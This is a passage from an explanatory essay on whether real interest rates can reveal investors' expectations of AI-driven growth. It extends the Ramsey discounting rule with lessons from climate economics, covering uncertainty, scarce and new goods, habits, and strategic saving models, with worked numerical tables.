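These explanations are all incomplete, but they differ on whether a fall in yields means lower or higher expected growth, which climate economists never had to argue about. Around 17 releases in an earlier sample, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points. The Ramsey rule with η = 2 implies that expected growth fell by about 0.045 points a year, while Lustig, Kung and Paron's estimate implies that it rose by about 0.013 points. Under the Ramsey rule, expected growth falls for any positive η. Stern's η of 1 would double the fall to 0.09 points, and an η of 5 would cut it to less than 0.02.

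## What if the equation itself fails for very large changes?

Forecasting growth from a yield assumes that the Ramsey rule still holds when growth is far outside its usual range. Climate economists faced a similar problem, because effects that the simple rule omits can build up over a century until they outweigh the ones it includes. Some of the effects they added to the rule could also change a forecast of AI-driven growth, and a few could invalidate it.

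### Uncertain growth

In normal times the extended rule's uncertainty term, −½η² × (variance of growth), is small. With the US growth rate's standard deviation of 3.6 points, it lowers the rate by 0.06 points at η = 1 and 0.26 points at η = 2.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year from today onwards, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%. Average growth is 4.8% and the standard deviation is 8.4 points. The uncertainty is about which growth rate will last, so a wrong guess compounds, and the variance term has to be multiplied by the number of years until the bond pays. With δ = 1% and η = 1, and a yield of 3% if AI were impossible, the results are:

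| Years until the bond pays | Rule with the uncertainty term | Exact average over the two futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 30 | −4.8% | 3.4% |

The rule works for one year but is badly wrong over longer periods. At ten years it already has the wrong sign, with a chance of a boom lowering the yield below 3% when it should raise it. The term is exact only for bell-shaped risks, in which bad surprises are as likely as good ones. A bell curve with these figures has a one in six chance that consumption shrinks by more than 3.6% a year for thirty years, leaving people with about a third of what they have now. A safe bond would be extremely valuable to them, so these outcomes dominate the calculation, although neither of the two futures resembles them. Averaging over the futures one by one, as the bond-pricing formula does, avoids the error.

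Chow and colleagues point out that if news raises future consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none, the interest rate must rise, however uncertain people become. Uncertainty can lower the rate only if AI also makes some outcomes worse.

It doesn't take many bad outcomes. Suppose investors see a 30% chance of a boom so large that a bond payment would be nearly worthless to them. The next table gives the chance of hardship that would cancel the boom's effect on the yield completely, assuming that the government still pays its bonds:

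| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI halves consumption | 30% | 10% |
| AI cuts consumption to a tenth | 3.3% | 0.3% |

At η = 2, a one in ten chance that AI halves people's consumption would keep a one in three chance of explosive growth from showing up in interest rates. A higher η gives such fears more weight, the same reversal climate economists found when they considered catastrophes.

Weitzman took this logic to its limit in 2009. If people can only estimate how variable growth is from a limited record, terrible outcomes remain likely enough that the average of c^(−η) is infinite. Society should then give up almost anything to deliver one certain unit of consumption to the future. Critics replied that the first units delivered would remove the infinity, and that the answer depends on how one treats consumption near zero. Investors in inflation-linked bonds don't reason this way. At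 November's yield of 3.24%, they paid about 38 cents for an inflation-adjusted dollar due in thirty years. Perhaps they think ruin is very unlikely, or doubt that the Treasury would pay in a ruined world.

### Uncertainty about the rate itself

Weitzman had earlier considered what a planner should do if she doesn't know the right discount rate. He argued that she should average the present values that the candidate rates give, and not the rates themselves. Suppose she thinks Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% are equally likely to be right:

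| Years ahead | Average present value of $1 | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 cents | 3.2% |
| 30 | 42 cents | 2.9% |
| 100 | 12.5 cents | 2.1% |
| 300 | 0.7 cents | 1.6% |

The equivalent rate starts near the average of the two rates and falls toward the lower one as the horizon lengthens. At 5.5%, a dollar a century away is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of its average value comes from the possibility that 1.4% is right.

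Heal accepts the mathematics but questions whether it makes sense to treat economists' competing proposals for the right rate as a lottery. He also worries that a planner who uses a declining rate will later want to abandon her plan. That problem arises if the disagreement is about δ. If the planner is instead uncertain about growth, she changes her plan only when she learns something new, which is harmless.

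Christian Gollier raised another difficulty in 2004. He averaged what a dollar invested today would grow to, instead of what a future dollar is worth today. Over a century, a dollar grows to about $4 at the lower rate and $245 at the higher one. The average is $124, which is a return of 4.8% a year, and this equivalent rate rises with the length of the investment. Economists later reconciled the two methods by also accounting for how much people in each future would need the money.

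For AI, the equivalent of Weitzman's lowest rate is the 3% that applies if the boom never comes. The exact yields in the first table approach it as the horizon lengthens, falling from 5.5% to 3.4%. A bond's price comes mostly from the futures in which its owner still needs the money, which is also why the AI increment has a ceiling.

Ordinary uncertainty about long-run growth also lowers the baseline slightly. If investors are unsure of average growth by one percentage point, as Barrage and Nordhaus assume, the 30-year baseline falls by 0.15 points at η = 1 and 0.6 points at η = 2. With Chow and colleagues' parameters, this raises the minimum chance of AI consistent with November's yield from 12% to 16%. This correction matters less than the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters.

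### Goods that stay scarce

The simple rule treats consumption as a single good. Forests and clean water don't grow with the economy, so each becomes more valuable relative to manufactured goods as people get richer. In 2007, Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out what this does to the discount rate. Let s be the environment's share of the value of everything people consume, and let ε be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one kind of good with the other. The rate for manufactured goods becomes

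r = δ + [(1 − s)η + s/ε] × g_c + s(η − 1/ε) × g_e

where g_c is the growth of manufactured consumption and g_e is the growth of environmental goods. The price of environmental goods relative to manufactured ones meanwhile rises at (g_c − g_e)/ε a year.

With Nordhaus's δ = 1.5% and η = 2, g_c = 2%, no growth in environmental goods, and ε = 0.5, the discount rate for manufactured goods is still 5.5%. But the relative price of environmental goods rises by 4% a year, so the effective discount rate on environmental losses is only 1.5%. An environmental loss a hundred years from now that would cost a dollar at today's prices is therefore worth 22 cents today, compared with 0.4 cents under the simple rule and 25 cents at Stern's discount rate.

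Sterner and Martin Persson put such a good into Nordhaus's model in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). They concluded that rising relative prices can justify as large an extra cut in emissions as a low discount rate can. A climate economist who dislikes Stern's ethics could therefore still arrive at Stern's policy. The result depends heavily on ε. If people could replace lost nature with manufactured goods fairly easily, the relative price of nature would rise slowly and most of the effect would disappear. Heal thinks low substitutability is the better assumption, because people need a minimum of water and food that no manufactured product can replace.

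AI could also make some goods abundant while others stay scarce, such as land in good locations or the attention of other people. Suppose a tenth of today's spending goes on scarce goods, whose supply keeps growing at 1.8%, while AI raises the growth of everything else to 30%. With ε = 0.5, the scarce goods' share of spending rises to half after about eight years. Total consumption, properly weighted, never exceeds ten times what it would have been without AI, however long the boom lasts. At η = 1, a bond payment therefore keeps at least a tenth of the value it would have had without AI. Cotra's probabilities then add 2.5 points to the 30-year yield instead of 2.9, so scarcity hardly affects the inference in this example.

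### Goods that don't exist yet

New goods can have a much larger effect. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, imagined a society called the Golden Horde, where horses are the only consumption good. Economists there could estimate η by measuring how quickly people tire of having more horses, but they could not use that estimate to work out how much a richer person would value antibiotics or a telephone. Trammell argues that modern estimates of η have the same weakness.

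Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available in 1836 would have been almost worthless to him, but he might have paid a fortune for a drug that did not yet exist. If new goods like that keep appearing, people may still value an extra dollar highly after decades of growth, and so have a reason to save now to buy them later.

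A simple version shows how this changes the rule. Suppose people divide their spending evenly among equally good kinds of goods, and the number of kinds grows at m a year. Consumption of each kind then grows at only g − m, and the rule becomes

r = δ + η(g − m)

With g = 2%, m = 1% and η = 2, growth adds two points to the rate, just as it does with η = 1 and no new goods. If growth rose to 30% and the number of kinds of goods still grew half as fast as consumption, growth would add 30 points. The yield would stay the same only if the number of kinds grew at 29% a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

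Economists have used the same mechanism to explain ordinary financial data. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) models an economy in which new groups of products raise the future value of money, so people save more and the riskless rate falls. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell claims that new products explain how people can save a lot even though the value of extra consumption within any one year falls steeply. Nicholas Decker applied the idea to AI in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*. If a future dollar buys a far better television than today's dollar does, people might want to save more, and the approach of advanced AI could lower yields. His example works only if price statistics miss the improvement, because a better television that statisticians count as more consumption is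 already part of g.

How complete would the offset have to be? The next table uses Cotra's probabilities, η = 1 and a 15% chance that AI's arrival is fatal:

| Share of AI's extra growth that new goods offset | Addition to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 points |
| Half | 2.4 points |
| Nine-tenths | 1.1 points |
| All | 0.3 points |

Even if new goods offset nine-tenths of the extra growth, yields would still rise by a percentage point. If they offset all of it, only the chance of extinction would raise yields. Chow and colleagues also note that new goods could cancel the effect of aligned AI on interest rates but not the effect of AI that kills everyone.

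Trammell thinks the offset is only partial. In a comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, he wrote that new goods have historically "mitigated but not overturned" the fall in the value of extra consumption. He expects the same in an AI boom, and thinks most investors would too, so he still treats a low rate as evidence that few of them expect advanced AI soon. But he accepted that if AI let people buy much longer lives, they might value an extra dollar more after the boom than before it. How much more would depend on the price of each added decade, which nobody can estimate now.

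### Consumption compared with other people's

People may also care about how their consumption compares with that of others, which economists call external habit. In the simple economy he used to test η, Dasgupta assumed, as Stern and Nordhaus did, that a person's wellbeing depends only on her own consumption. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which only the difference between a person's consumption and the average matters. If a boom makes everybody richer by the same amount, these differences stay the same, an extra dollar is as useful as before, and the yield doesn't change.

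This result seems to need the extreme assumption. Suppose people subtract 90% of average consumption from their own and care about what remains. If everybody's consumption grows at 30%, the remaining tenth also grows at 30%, so growth still adds ηg to the rate. If people instead care about the ratio of their own consumption to the average, an extra dollar improves a person's ratio by less when everyone else is richer, and the rule becomes r = δ + g whatever η is. Growth of 30% would still give a rate of about 31%. Habits based on a person's own past consumption don't remove the link between growth and interest rates either, according to the studies that Chow and colleagues review.

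### Who receives the gains

Climate models such as Nordhaus's and Stern's use average consumption, and Dasgupta did the same to keep his analysis simple. But the g that matters for a project is the consumption growth of the people who benefit from it. If warming mainly harms people whose consumption isn't growing, the growth term is zero and the right discount rate is δ, which is 1.5% with Nordhaus's parameters instead of 5.5%.

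For AI, g is the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds. Chow and colleagues discuss models in which people can't insure against personal risks, such as losing a job, so the rule gains a term that lowers the interest rate. In the simplest of these models, the term doesn't depend on growth, so expecting AI raises the yield by as much as it would without the term. If AI makes jobs less secure, the term gets larger and counteracts the rise.

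The model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) goes the other way. Households start with equal wealth and don't know when AI will arrive. When it does, machines replace all human labour, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Workers' former wages go to whoever controls the machines, and a household's share of that income depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the baseline, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. The model uses η = 1 and δ of about 1%, and it leaves out extinction.

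Households in this model want capital for its ordinary return and also for the share of AI labour it would bring. They would borrow without limit to buy more of it unless borrowing cost more than capital earned, so the interest rate rises above the return on capital. The gap depends on the chance that AI arrives in the coming period and on the value of the future wages that extra capital would secure. Maresca ran the model with two sets of arrival probabilities, and compared each run with one in which wealth doesn't affect the shares:

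| | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, shares don't depend on wealth | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's forecast, shares proportional to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus forecast, shares don't depend on wealth | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus forecast, shares proportional to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

In the comparison runs, the prospect of a boom barely affects one-year rates, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Competition for shares affects them immediately, because a household has to own the capital before AI arrives. Making the shares far more sensitive to wealth raises the one-year rates only a little further, to 10.87% and 18.51%. Because every household saves more, none gains on the others, and all of them consume less in the meantime.

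If this model were right, low yields would be even stronger evidence against early AI. But it predicts that households save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. It also assumes a fixed total supply of AI labour, whereas real companies could build more.

The most doubtful assumption for interpreting bond yields is that only capital counts toward a household's share of AI. A rich bondholder would presumably also do well in competing for AI, whether through markets or politics. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would have the same extra value, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls as people save more. So the same competition could push yields up or down, depending on which assets people think will help them.

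Maresca's 2026 model reverses the result. Households in the model differ from one another, and the riskless rate falls. The equity premium, the extra return that investors demand on shares, also widens from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced. Shares would therefore return about 20% a year while safe bonds paid almost nothing, and someone who looked only at bonds would see no sign of the boom.

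### What a different η could imitate

If new goods always arrive in the same proportion to growth, they affect yields exactly as a lower η would. The η of about 0.95 implied by Chow and colleagues' fitted line would then already include the effect, so subtracting it again would count it twice. A lower η matches the effect of scarce goods less exactly, because that effect grows as the boom goes on. In the example above, though, scarce goods reduce the AI increment about as much as lowering η from 1 to a little over 0.5 would. The Ramsey rule with a smaller η therefore handles both cases tolerably well unless AI changes the proportions, for instance by inventing products much faster than it expands production.

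No positive η can make growth that investors are certain of lower the yield. Fear of hardship can lower it, and so can gains that go to people who don't buy bonds, so these are the most serious threats to the inference. Neither seems far-fetched, and investors could easily expect a boom and fear losing their jobs in it. New goods could also hide a harmless boom by completely offsetting the effect of growth on the yield, but new kinds of goods would have to appear at an unprecedented rate. Pure external habit seems the least likely explanation, because even a small concern for one's own standard of living brings the growth term back.

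Adjusting η can't reproduce the way strategic saving raises yields either. To get Maresca's 9.85% from the rule with δ = 1% and growth of 1.8%, η would have to be 4.9, but the rate would then be 9.85% even if nobody expected AI. AI moves yields in opposite directions in Maresca's 2025 and 2026 models, so a forecaster could look instead at the gap between the return on capital and the yield on safe bonds. In the 2025 model, bonds pay more than capital earns while people wait for AI, whereas in the 2026 model, shares return far more than bonds. Data on company profits and share prices might help distinguish the models, though investors' attitudes to risk also affect the gap.
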